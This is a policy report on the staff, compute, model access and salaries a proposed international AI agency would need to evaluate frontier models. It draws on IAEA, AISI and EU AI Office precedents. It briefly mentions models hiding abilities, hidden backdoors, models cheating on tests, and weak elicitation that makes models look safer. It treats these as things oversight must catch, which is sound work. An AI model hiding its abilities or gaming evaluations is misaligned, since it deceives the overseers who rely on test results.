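# The staff, computing power and model access an international AI agency would need

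## What an international AI agency would do and why it needs its own experts

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set safety standards for the most capable AI systems and check whether the companies and states building them comply. The proposal took hold in 2023, when public figures including António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model. The European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries have since signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside experts to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider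 a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when the text came out.

A treaty could give an international AI agency wide legal powers, but the agency would be unable to do its work if it could not hire people who understand AI systems, run large experiments or get access to the models. Several existing organisations have faced similar problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators near Geneva that physicists from many countries share. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts on its own supercomputers for the states that fund it. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory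 (EMBL) runs life-science laboratories and public biological databases for its member states. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The EU AI Office is the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### How developers train and run a frontier model, and how others test it

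A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time, and a developer is a company or state body that trains one. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. The developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, and a program compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and successful work on tasks such as programming. Running the model is simpler. Chips use the parameters to compute an answer to each request. In much current use, the model also works as an agent, calling software tools, reading the results and continuing for hours.

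All of this requires compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. On Belfield's figures, another ten-thousandfold increase by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspecting data centres is plausible only because a site of that size is hard to hide. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train strong models with far less compute or to spread training over many small sites.

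Several governments have used a compute threshold, often 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which models deserve scrutiny. They use compute as a proxy for danger because a model's abilities often become known only after it is trained. Identifying those abilities requires an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To measure hacking skill, testers might build a copy of a company network with known flaws, give the model an intruder's usual tools, and count how often it gets in.

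A success in such a test proves the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers gave it poor tools, clumsy instructions or too little time. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with better tools and prompts, further training and more computing time. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in once in twenty attempts. A tester who runs it once will most likely record a failure, but for an attacker who can make fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Testers need fifty times the compute to run that many attempts, and they need experience to know which tool or extra training would raise the one-in-twenty rate. The result of an evaluation therefore depends on the testers' skill as well as the model's, and weak testers will tend to report that a model is safer than it is.

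### The main proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the functions an international body might perform into four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring scientists together to agree on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, modeled on the vaccine partnership Gavi, would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. An AI Safety Project, whose nearest precedent is CERN, would give leading researchers compute and models for safety work.

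In this report, "the agency" means an Advanced AI Governance Organization that monitors compliance. It conducts tests and inspections but does not build frontier models.

How much expertise the agency needs depends heavily on how it monitors. Ho and colleagues describe a range of methods, the mildest of which is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. A more intrusive method is for a body to check whether each country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. This is roughly how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, operate. The most intrusive method is to detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the IAEA's model. Self-reporting requires little more than a competent secretariat, while detection and inspection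 require engineers. Agreement gets harder to reach as monitoring gets more intrusive, so states are least likely to accept the kind that needs the most experts.

The paper raises two doubts about its AI Safety Project that apply equally to a testing agency. Developers might not grant enough access to their models, and drawing safety researchers away from the leading companies might do more harm than good.

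Belfield is more concerned with how to get there. The proposed "International AI Agency" would grow out of national bodies in five phases:

1. National institutes such as AISI evaluate the generation of models due in 2025.
2. The institutes build up their international network, set up secure ways to share data, and specialise. One might concentrate on biological misuse while another studies models' internal workings.
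3. Governments use the series of international AI summits to turn shared practice into agreed safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins with light checks. Did the company publish the safety policy it promised? Did its security match the level which that policy required? Cryptographic methods that show whether chips are busy, without revealing what they are computing, could come later.
5. Auditors and inspectors make trial visits to the largest data centres, perhaps only to examine randomly chosen chips and racks for signs that someone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

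By late 2026 governments had roughly reached the second phase and begun parts of the third. The fifth could be a long way off. Belfield points out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its model text for inspections until the early 1970s.

The staff an agency needs depends heavily on whom it monitors. Belfield's agency would monitor particular firms and computing clusters, so it would need people who can audit a company like OpenAI. A rival 2023 proposal from Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify jurisdictions and leave the firms to national regulators, so that body would need people who can audit a regulator. Belfield calls the difference a spectrum, and an agency could well start by certifying jurisdictions and move towards monitoring firms directly.

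### The agency's jobs

Together, the proposals give the agency five jobs. These jobs need very different resources, especially compute and model access. Black-box access only lets a tester send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets the tester inspect or alter the model's parameters and internal activity.

| Job | People | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | Machine-learning engineers skilled in elicitation; specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | By far the most: many attempts per task, and sometimes further training | The model before release; white-box access for some tests |
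| Review developers' safety claims | Senior researchers who know how such systems fail; statisticians | Moderate, to repeat the experiments that matter most | The developer's argument, the raw results behind it, and internal documents |
| Inspect sites | Data-centre and chip engineers; security specialists | Little | Entry to buildings, hardware inventories, usage records and staff |
| Investigate incidents | Forensic security investigators; researchers who study model behaviour | Short bursts, to replay what happened | Logs, the exact version of the model, and the people involved |
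| Advise governments | Scientists who can write for ministers; lawyers and policy analysts | Little | The findings of the other four jobs, and public sources |

Reviewing safety claims mainly means assessing a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants already write them. An AI developer might typically claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it failed certain tests. The reviewer has to judge whether the tests were hard enough, and whether the testers did enough to draw out the model's abilities, for that failure to be good evidence. Someone who has never run such tests will struggle to judge this.

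Inspection requires a different kind of knowledge. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The IAEA requires an itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility, and the AI counterpart is a hardware inventory report that covers a data centre's chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec rates this tool's feasibility as low for now because it presupposes a central body with the power to demand the reports. The lists would also be of little use on their own, since IAEA staff look for mismatches between what a state declares, what inspectors find and what public sources show.

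Advice to governments draws on work that takes fewer resources. The IAEA keeps a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts that software updates twice a day. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because it doesn't need anyone's consent. A small team could start one before any treaty existed.

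The precedent for handling incidents is the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information and lets countries ask for help in a nuclear emergency, as Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. Speed is the hard part of both incident response and inspections made on suspicion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notification. An agency with similar powers over data centres would need staff on call, with security clearances and travel papers already in order.

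### The case for in-house experts

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argued for in-house technical capacity two years before the first national AI safety institutes opened. A public body without it cannot check what others say about the technology, and the people who know the most about it often have a stake in the rules. If they become the only source on what is possible, they can shape the rules in their own interest. Stix proposes giving the institution some compute, data and testing facilities of its own, along with staff from several disciplines who can use them. This would let governments check claims without becoming technology companies.

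Stix accepts that an institution can combine its own experts with outside specialists, drawn from a network or a standing panel. But its staff must still know enough to ask those specialists the right questions. Elicitation makes this knowledge more important than it was in 2021, because a careful contractor and a careless one may both report that the model failed the test, and only a reader who understands how the test worked can tell their reports apart.

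Stix reasons from how institutions behave and does not compare bodies with and without such capacity, so the paper identifies a danger but does not show how large it is.

Wasil stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It inspects, weighs evidence and reports, and the UN Security Council or individual states decide what follows. Its inspectors' findings on Iran's secret nuclear programme led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal, from which the United States withdrew in 2018. An agency in that position has little to offer except findings that hostile governments cannot easily dismiss. Findings from a contractor or a rival state's institute would be easier to dismiss.

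### The case for relying on national institutes and contractors

A practical objection to the agency having its own testers is that people who can test frontier models are scarce, and most of them already work for developers, national institutes or specialist firms. A new agency would add few people to this pool and would mostly hire from it. Every tester it hired away from AISI would leave AISI weaker. Developers would also have one more organisation asking to test their models. Belfield notes that companies do not want to arrange access in many different ways or repeat tests that yield the same evidence. If one institute is already strong on biological risks and another on cyberattacks, the agency could set the standard, collect the results and leave the testing to those institutes.

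States may also fear that international inspectors will pass secrets to their adversaries, as Ho and colleagues observe. A government that lets its own institute examine a model's parameters may refuse international staff the same access. Stix expects founding states to demand a share of the agency's posts, which can make subject expertise count for less in hiring.

Recent political developments have mostly gone in this direction too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which five other governments and ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in November, promises a common framework for evaluations. It assigns oversight to national authorities, supported by independent third-party evaluators, and calls on the existing network of institutes to make results comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring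 a self-regulatory standards body modelled on the US organisation that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

All these arrangements are weak on independence. A national institute answers to a government that may want its own companies to win. A contractor may depend on developers for access and future work. According to Stix, an investigator must be independent of those it investigates, including governments. If the American and Chinese institutes tested the same model and disagreed, someone would have to decide which had tested it properly.

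Even an agency that delegated as much as possible would need some experts of its own to choose its contractors, read their reports and settle disputes of that kind. People still disagree about how many it would need, and about whether people who only read others' evaluations can stay good enough to judge them.

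## Working out how many people the agency needs and with what skills

An agency can estimate its staff by counting its tasks, judging how long each one takes, and dividing by the time one person works in a year. Testing is the easiest of the five jobs to treat this way. Suppose developers release 30 major models a year and the agency tests each one in five risk areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous action, manipulation of people, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Suppose also that each area takes eight person-weeks, say two people for four weeks. The yearly workload is

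30 × 5 × 8 = 1,200 person-weeks.

After leave, public holidays, illness and some training, one person works about 42 weeks a year. Doing 1,200 weeks of work a year would therefore take 29 full-time evaluators (1,200 ÷ 42 = 28.6).

The agency also needs staff to build the tests. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, drew up a budget for a fully equipped version of the US government's testing centre. It included $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. At IFP's all-in cost of about $350,000 per post, that pays for roughly 70 people on the first task and 39 on the second. IFP expects most of the building to come early, because finished tests should last for years before they need major updates, and the builders can then move on to other work. That seems optimistic, because once every new model passes a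 test, the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones and has to be replaced with a harder test. The estimate below therefore keeps four builders per risk area permanently.

| Group | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 1,200 person-weeks | 29 |
| Test builders | 4 per risk area | 20 |
| Software and computing engineers | 1 for every 4 evaluators and builders | 12 |
| Security staff | One post covered day and night, plus 5 specialists | 10 |
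| Site inspectors | 40 visits × 4 people × 3 weeks = 480 person-weeks | 11 |
| Safety-case reviewers | 30 cases × 8 weeks = 240 person-weeks | 6 |
| Incident investigators | Standing team | 6 |
| *Technical staff* | | *94* |
| Lawyers and policy advisers | Fixed | 10 |
| Managers and support staff | 1 for every 6 of the above | 17 |
| *Total* | | *121* |

Keeping one security post staffed around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and an employee who works 40 hours a week for 42 weeks a year covers an average of about 32 of them. The agency would need at least one such post if it held unreleased models or developers' secrets.

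### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases a year | 30 | 15 to 60 | 97 to 168 |
| Risk areas | 5 | 3 to 8 | 92 to 163 |
| Person-weeks per area | 8 | 4 to 24 | 100 to 204 |
| Test builders per area | 4 | 2 to 10 | 107 to 166 |
| Site visits a year | 40 | 20 to 80 | 116 to 135 |
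| Managers and support staff | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10, up to AISI's proportions | 114 to 261 |

The number of working weeks hardly matters: anything between 38 and 46 moves the total by fewer than ten people.

The most important assumption for the technical staff is the time spent on each risk area. Doubling it has much the same effect as doubling the number of releases, but its plausible range is wider. Four person-weeks would be enough to run an existing automated test and write up the scores. Twenty-four would let six people spend a month building better tools for the model, training it further and comparing it with human experts. IFP explains that the work tends towards the upper end because, besides the elicitation itself, testers have to read what the model did to see whether it really solved the problem or the question was faulty. If a test has 200 tasks and the model attempts each one 20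 times, testers have 4,000 records to check. At six minutes each, that takes 400 hours, or ten person-weeks, which is more than the whole allowance of eight. AI tools can do much of this reading, and if they do it reliably, the time needed could fall a long way.

The last row has the widest range. IFP assumed between six and ten technical staff for each support worker, and gave AISI as one of its comparisons. But AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, only about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since IFP counts leadership and operations, but not policy teams, as support. Even so, an agency with 94 technical staff and AISI's proportions would employ 261 people. An international body would probably need closer to 261 people than 121, because it would also need translators and staff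 to deal with dozens of member governments.

Staffing for the yearly average would also leave the agency short in busy weeks. If developers hand over each model four weeks before release, each needs ten people for those four weeks. On average, 2.3 models would be in testing at once, which 29 evaluators can just manage after absences. If releases came at random, three or more models would be in testing at once about 40 per cent of the time. To keep up 95 per cent of the time, the agency would need capacity for five models at once, which takes 62 evaluators. Moving the 20 test builders to evaluation in busy weeks would raise capacity to almost four models, enough about 90 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the agency would have to borrow people or postpone some tests.

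### How the estimate compares with real bodies

The closest comparison is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it an additional £120 million. The estimate of 94 technical staff is very near AISI's figure, but this is partly luck, because AISI does not inspect data centres and many of its researchers work on remedies, such as ways to control models that do not behave as intended. AISI also has little spare capacity. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with new duties.

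The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Not all of them work on enforcement, because the Office also promotes AI research and innovation. The two units that enforce the rules and examine the most advanced models have 71 staff in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows, which would bring the two units to about 111.

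Critics want the Office to have far more staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in those two units alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither figure transfers directly to an international agency, because the Office has over 100 legal responsibilities and can fine companies, which requires lawyers as well as testers. In 2025, Transformer cited a budget of €46.5 million for the Office.

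The American centre is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. IFP counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a two-year loan. At IFP's cost per post, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, even if the centre bought no compute. NIST, the US standards institute that houses it, describes its teams only as small. That money is supposed to cover many tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary testing agreements with companies, evaluations of American and foreign systems, searches for hidden backdoors, and work on international standards.

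IFP estimates that the full list would cost $84 million a year, and a reduced version $26 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP's four workstreams add up to $52 million, or about 149 people. Adding support staff at IFP's ratios would bring the total to between 164 and 174 people.

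An agency that tests and inspects should probably plan for about 250 people, 100 or so of them technical. The developers would still have more experts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, according to a 2025 analysis by LawAI, a research institute. The agency would not need as many, because most of those researchers build safeguards, which it would only have to check. But a developer could assign more people to defend a disputed result than the agency could assign to question it.

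### Which skills are scarce

Many of the agency's posts call for people who are expensive but not rare. Software engineers, data-centre engineers, statisticians, ordinary computer-security staff and lawyers work in every large economy, and the agency could find them by advertising. The scarce skills are the ones that people can learn in only a few places:

- Elicitation takes long practice with the newest models and a lot of compute.
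- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, for instance to see whether it is hiding an ability. It is still a young research field, so the agency would be hiring researchers and not technicians.
- Few organisations have ever trained a frontier model. Someone who has done it can tell whether a developer's account of its training is plausible, and can carry out the further training that some tests require.
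- Cyber testing needs people who can both break into a well-defended network and get an AI model to do so. Plenty of people can do the first.
- Biological testing needs scientists who know which steps in making a weapon are really hard, and who can turn that knowledge into a safe test.

Finding biological, chemical and nuclear specialists may be harder for an international body than for a national one. IFP expects the American centre to build its tests in these areas with government departments that already employ such specialists. An international agency has no such departments, and member states will be wary of sharing what they know about weapons.

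LawAI sorts AI security experts into eight groups, from basic safety research to hardware and data forensics, and finds that the great majority of those in the United States work outside government. In Europe, Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told parliament that most of the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That may reflect what the unit needs, or it may mean that the Commission found security specialists more easily than people who have trained large models.

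Of the 55 evaluators, test builders and safety-case reviewers, 20 would need to be leaders in their field: two senior people in each risk area, six reviewers, and four specialists in interpretability and large-scale training. These are the posts for which the agency would compete directly with developers, and hiring more junior staff, however good, could not make up for leaving them empty.

### How a weak staff would show in the work

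When an agency has too few staff, the signs are mostly omissions. It publishes reports after the model is released, covers three risk areas instead of five, or reuses last year's tests. Reading the records of what the model did during testing is probably the first task to be dropped, because nobody outside the agency can tell. If nobody reads them, the agency may count cheating as success or a broken question as the model's failure.

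The American centre's record gives some idea of what a small agency misses. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several flaws that AISI found and none that the American centre found. AISI has almost six times the centre's money and more than three times its staff. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the US administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and the centre's staff may have passed findings to the companies or to other agencies in private. Transformer also reports that many people rate the centre's experts among the strongest in Washington, so its weakness is not a lack of seniority.

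A staff that is too junior is harder to spot, because its reports can be complete and on time even when poor elicitation has made a model look safe. One warning sign is a report that gives the result but not how hard the testers tried to get a different one. Another is a conclusion that is weakened whenever the developer objects. The worst is when outsiders soon get the same model to do what the agency reported it could not. The problem can't be detected from headcount. Transformer found that in 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff but had not yet filled the posts of head of its safety unit and lead scientific adviser.

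The agency could check its evaluations by having a second team repeat one in ten without seeing the first team's results. Under the starting assumptions, this would take 120 person-weeks a year, or about three more evaluators.

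## Setting pay: international civil service salaries against the AI labour market

An international AI agency would probably take its pay rules from the United Nations. The UN and most of its related agencies, including the IAEA, belong to the UN common system, a shared set of salaries, allowances and staff conditions. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which oversees the system, says one purpose of the system is to stop member organisations from competing with each other for staff. But the AI agency would compete for staff mainly with AI developers, which would be outside the system.

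### How the UN builds a salary

Under the Noblemaire principle, UN professional pay must match that of the best-paid national civil service, because otherwise people from that country would have little reason to join. The benchmark today is the US federal civil service. UN officials in New York should earn 10 to 20 per cent more than Americans in comparable federal jobs in Washington, after adjusting for the cost of living (ICSC, 2026). The gap is now 17 per cent.

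In 2025 the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) checked whether the United States still paid its civil servants best, and found that those in Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands earned 26 to 36 per cent less. Staff representatives also wanted Switzerland and Singapore included, but the ICSC left them out because its method requires a large civil service and detailed pay data. The method compares one mid-career UN salary with the two nearest US federal grades. It does not include private pay, so AI researchers' market salaries could double without changing the UN scale.

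Professional staff hold grades from P-1, for beginners, to P-5, for senior experts and heads of section. Directors are D-1 or D-2. The table gives each grade's starting salary, taken from ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, and what that salary came to in Vienna in May 2026.

| Grade | Net base salary | Total in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | $43,834 | $66,700 |
| P-2 | $56,046 | $85,200 |
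| P-3 | $71,335 | $108,500 |
| P-4 | $86,027 | $130,800 |
| P-5 | $103,165 | $156,900 |
| D-1 | $117,953 | $179,400 |
| D-2 | $130,477 | $198,500 |

A senior inspector at the IAEA is a P-5, whose gross salary starts at $133,807. The UN deducts a "staff assessment", its internal version of income tax, which takes 17 per cent of the first $50,000, 24 per cent of the next $50,000 and 30 per cent of the rest. This comes to $30,642 and leaves $103,165, the net base salary in the IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* (2026), a job advertisement. The IAEA adds a post adjustment for the cost of living in Vienna, which was $53,749 at the time:

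$103,165 + $53,749 = $156,914 a year.

Most governments do not tax this income. A few, including the United States, tax their own citizens, and the UN reimburses those staff from a special fund. Staff still pay their share of pension and health insurance contributions from the total.

The post adjustment is a percentage of the net base, 52.1 per cent in this case. ICSC sets it so that pay at a given grade buys roughly the same amount in every city, with New York as the standard. *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026) gives the February 2026 figures as 56.3 for Vienna, 81.4 for London and 93.8 for Geneva. Vienna's figure also moves with the exchange rate, which probably explains most of the fall between February and May. Based on living costs alone, it would have been 59.6 in February. ICSC held it down to keep the New York margin at 17 per cent, which cost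 a new P-5 in Vienna about $3,400 a year.

Even an official rise in the scale may not raise anyone's pay. The UN General Assembly approved a 1.6 per cent increase in base salaries for January 2026 "on a no gain/no loss basis", according to *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System* by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. Post adjustments came down to offset the increase.

The benefits are generous, but they favour staff who stay longer. The IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff* set the employer's pension contribution at 15.8 per cent of pensionable pay, twice the employee's. Anyone who leaves within five years gets back only their own contributions, with 3.25 per cent interest. Since the IAEA's first contract usually runs for three years, a researcher who left at the end of it would get none of the employer's share.

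Staff with families receive the most. A spouse with little or no income adds 6 per cent to pay, under the United Nations' *Salaries and related allowances*, and each child adds $2,929. Staff who work outside their own country also receive an education grant towards their children's school and university fees, which averaged $14,159 per child in 2022/23, according to ICSC. A P-5 with a dependent spouse and two children at school could therefore receive about $200,500, against $156,900 for a single P-5. For a single programmer of 28, the most valuable extras would probably be six weeks' leave and the rental subsidy, which can cover up to 40 per cent of the rent.

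That programmer might not qualify as a P-5. The IAEA's *Professional staff* page lists requirements of seven years of relevant experience at P-4, ten at P-5 and fifteen for directors. Few people have worked on large language models for ten years. If the agency copied these rules, someone with five years at a leading developer would start at P-3, on $108,500. Lowering the experience requirement for a few technical posts would raise that person's pay by almost half without a new pay scale.

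### What developers pay in salary

Salaries in San Francisco buy much less than their size suggests, because taxes and prices there are high. The UN's post adjustment helps correct for this. It was 79.7 for San Francisco in February, so a P-5 posted there would have received $185,400, which the UN treats as equal in buying power to the Vienna salary. The table compares that sum with what a single person in California would keep from four round figures for company pay, after federal, state and payroll taxes at roughly 2026 rates.

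| Company pay before tax | After tax | Relative to a P-5 in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 salary | $187,000 | 1.0 |
| $400,000 salary | $239,000 | 1.3 |
| $600,000 salary | $340,000 | 1.8 |
| $1,000,000 salary and shares | $531,000 | 2.9 |

An engineer on $300,000 with no shares would live about as well as a P-5 official in Vienna. Someone on $400,000 would give up less than a quarter of their spending power by moving to the agency, and the education grant might make up the whole difference for a family. The UN can therefore compete for many engineers on salary alone.

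The bottom row is closer to what the agency's 20 leading experts could earn. Transformer reported in 2025 that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of a package that size is paid in shares.

### What developers pay in shares

Anthropic's filings for its stock market flotation in November 2026 show how much shares can be worth. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, employees held about 1.8 billion options, each a right to buy one share at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, their value was

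1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion.

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion. That averages about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, but the distribution is very uneven. Cameron cites outside estimates that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. This suggests a median of around $10 million, which a P-5 in Vienna would take 64 years to earn.

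These fortunes overstate what the agency has to compete with today. They come mostly from shares that Anthropic granted when it was worth a small fraction of its present value. Someone who joins now gets shares at roughly the current price and cannot expect them to rise thirtyfold. To attract new recruits, the agency has to compete with the yearly package in the last row of the table.

### What the flotation does to the reasons for staying

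Shares in a private company tie staff to it in two ways. Staff usually earn them over several years and lose any they have not yet earned if they leave, and the shares they already own are hard to sell. A flotation removes the second tie, though often only after a lock-up, during which insiders may not sell. Before Anthropic's flotation, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering letting existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and making the lock-ups longer than usual. Longer lock-ups would only delay some departures.

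Early employees have the least reason left to stay. Suppose one of them sells $10 million of shares, pays 45 per cent in tax and spends 3 per cent of the remainder each year. That provides $165,000 a year without working, slightly more than the full P-5 salary. Such a person could afford the pay cut to join the agency, but could also retire or start a company, so the agency would have to offer work they preferred to both. On the day of the flotation, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many would leave, and it is still too early to tell.

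A stock market listing also helps with conflicts of interest. The agency could hardly let someone test Claude while most of their wealth depended on Anthropic's share price. It can reasonably ask recruits to sell listed shares, which it could not easily have done while the company was private.

The flotation makes the agency's offer less attractive to people early in their careers. They have little wealth so far and many shares still to earn, and once the lock-up ends they can sell each batch as they earn it. Shares at Anthropic will then be close to a second salary. The agency may therefore find it easier to hire a few rich veterans than the mid-career engineers who would do most of its testing.

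### What other public bodies pay

On paper, the UN scale pays more than both AISI and the EU AI Office. AISI's top technical salary is £145,000, or about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance. That is roughly $120,000 at $1.35 to the pound, well below the $156,900 for a P-5, and London is the more expensive city. Transformer found that the EU AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax on them.

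Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that those would be good salaries in almost any other field but "they don't compete" in AI. AISI's best-paid researchers take home no more than the top of that EU range, yet AISI has hired much faster than the Office. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that pay was probably not the only thing holding the Office back. Transformer also blames the Office's slow procedures, its EU citizenship requirement and the political pressure to balance nationalities.

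### Staying on the UN scale

An agency inside the common system could start hiring under rules that governments already know, and its staff could move to and from other UN bodies, but it would have almost no control over its own pay. The General Assembly must approve changes to base salaries and child allowances, while ICSC decides some smaller items, such as hardship and danger pay. FICSA's *What is the UN Common System?* records that the change to base salaries planned for 2024 did not happen because the Assembly took no action on the subject.

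The Assembly is more interested in saving money than in recruitment. It has asked ICSC for options that would lower the target margin over US federal pay. ICSC replied in July 2026 that it would report in 2028, and proposed freezing New York pay until the end of that year. If the Assembly agrees, the post adjustment would spread the loss of purchasing power to Vienna. FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) quotes the federation's president, Imed Zaabar, warning that a freeze during high inflation would damage morale and trust.

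The common system has a bonus for experts in highly specialised fields, which the Assembly approved in 2015, but UN bodies have hardly ever used it. By 2022, ICSC knew of three payments, including $17,500 to a software developer at the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva and $15,000 to a partnerships specialist at UNICEF. Some ICSC members thought the term "highly specialized fields" was too vague. The organisations' representatives replied that the bonus was meant for rare cases, and that many organisations first had to change their internal rules. Neither amount would have made much difference to someone choosing between the agency and an AI developer.

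### Adopting a separate scale

Several international bodies set their own pay. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are UN specialised agencies but stay outside the common system. ECMWF and the OECD belong to the Coordinated Organisations, a small group with a shared method for setting salaries. CERN's Council of member states must approve pay there, and the board of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, must approve pay at the bank.

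ICSC compared net pay for equivalent grades in 2025 and found that it was 26.0 per cent higher at the OECD than at the UN, and 30.2 per cent higher at the World Bank. A P-5 in Vienna would receive about $198,000 at the OECD rate or $204,000 at the World Bank rate. The OECD figure is only a rough guide to pay at ECMWF, whose offices are in different countries.

The founding states could write such a scale into the agency's treaty or leave it to the governing council. Some ICSC members doubt that the World Bank is a fair comparison, because it earns its own income while UN bodies rely on member states' contributions. ICSC's staff answered that the Bank and UN bodies recruit from the same labour market. Both points are true, but the difference in funding probably matters more for the agency, because governments would have to pay for the higher scale every year.

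Staff elsewhere in the UN would object that they do similar work for less. CCISUA, another staff federation, already makes this complaint about the OECD and the World Bank. The usual reply is that everyone inside the agency would be on the same scale. The scale's main weakness is that lawyers, translators and accountants would therefore get the same increase, although the agency could hire them without it.

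### Adding a specialist allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* (2026), for researchers who attack models' safeguards, lists both parts for every level.

| AISI level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
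| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
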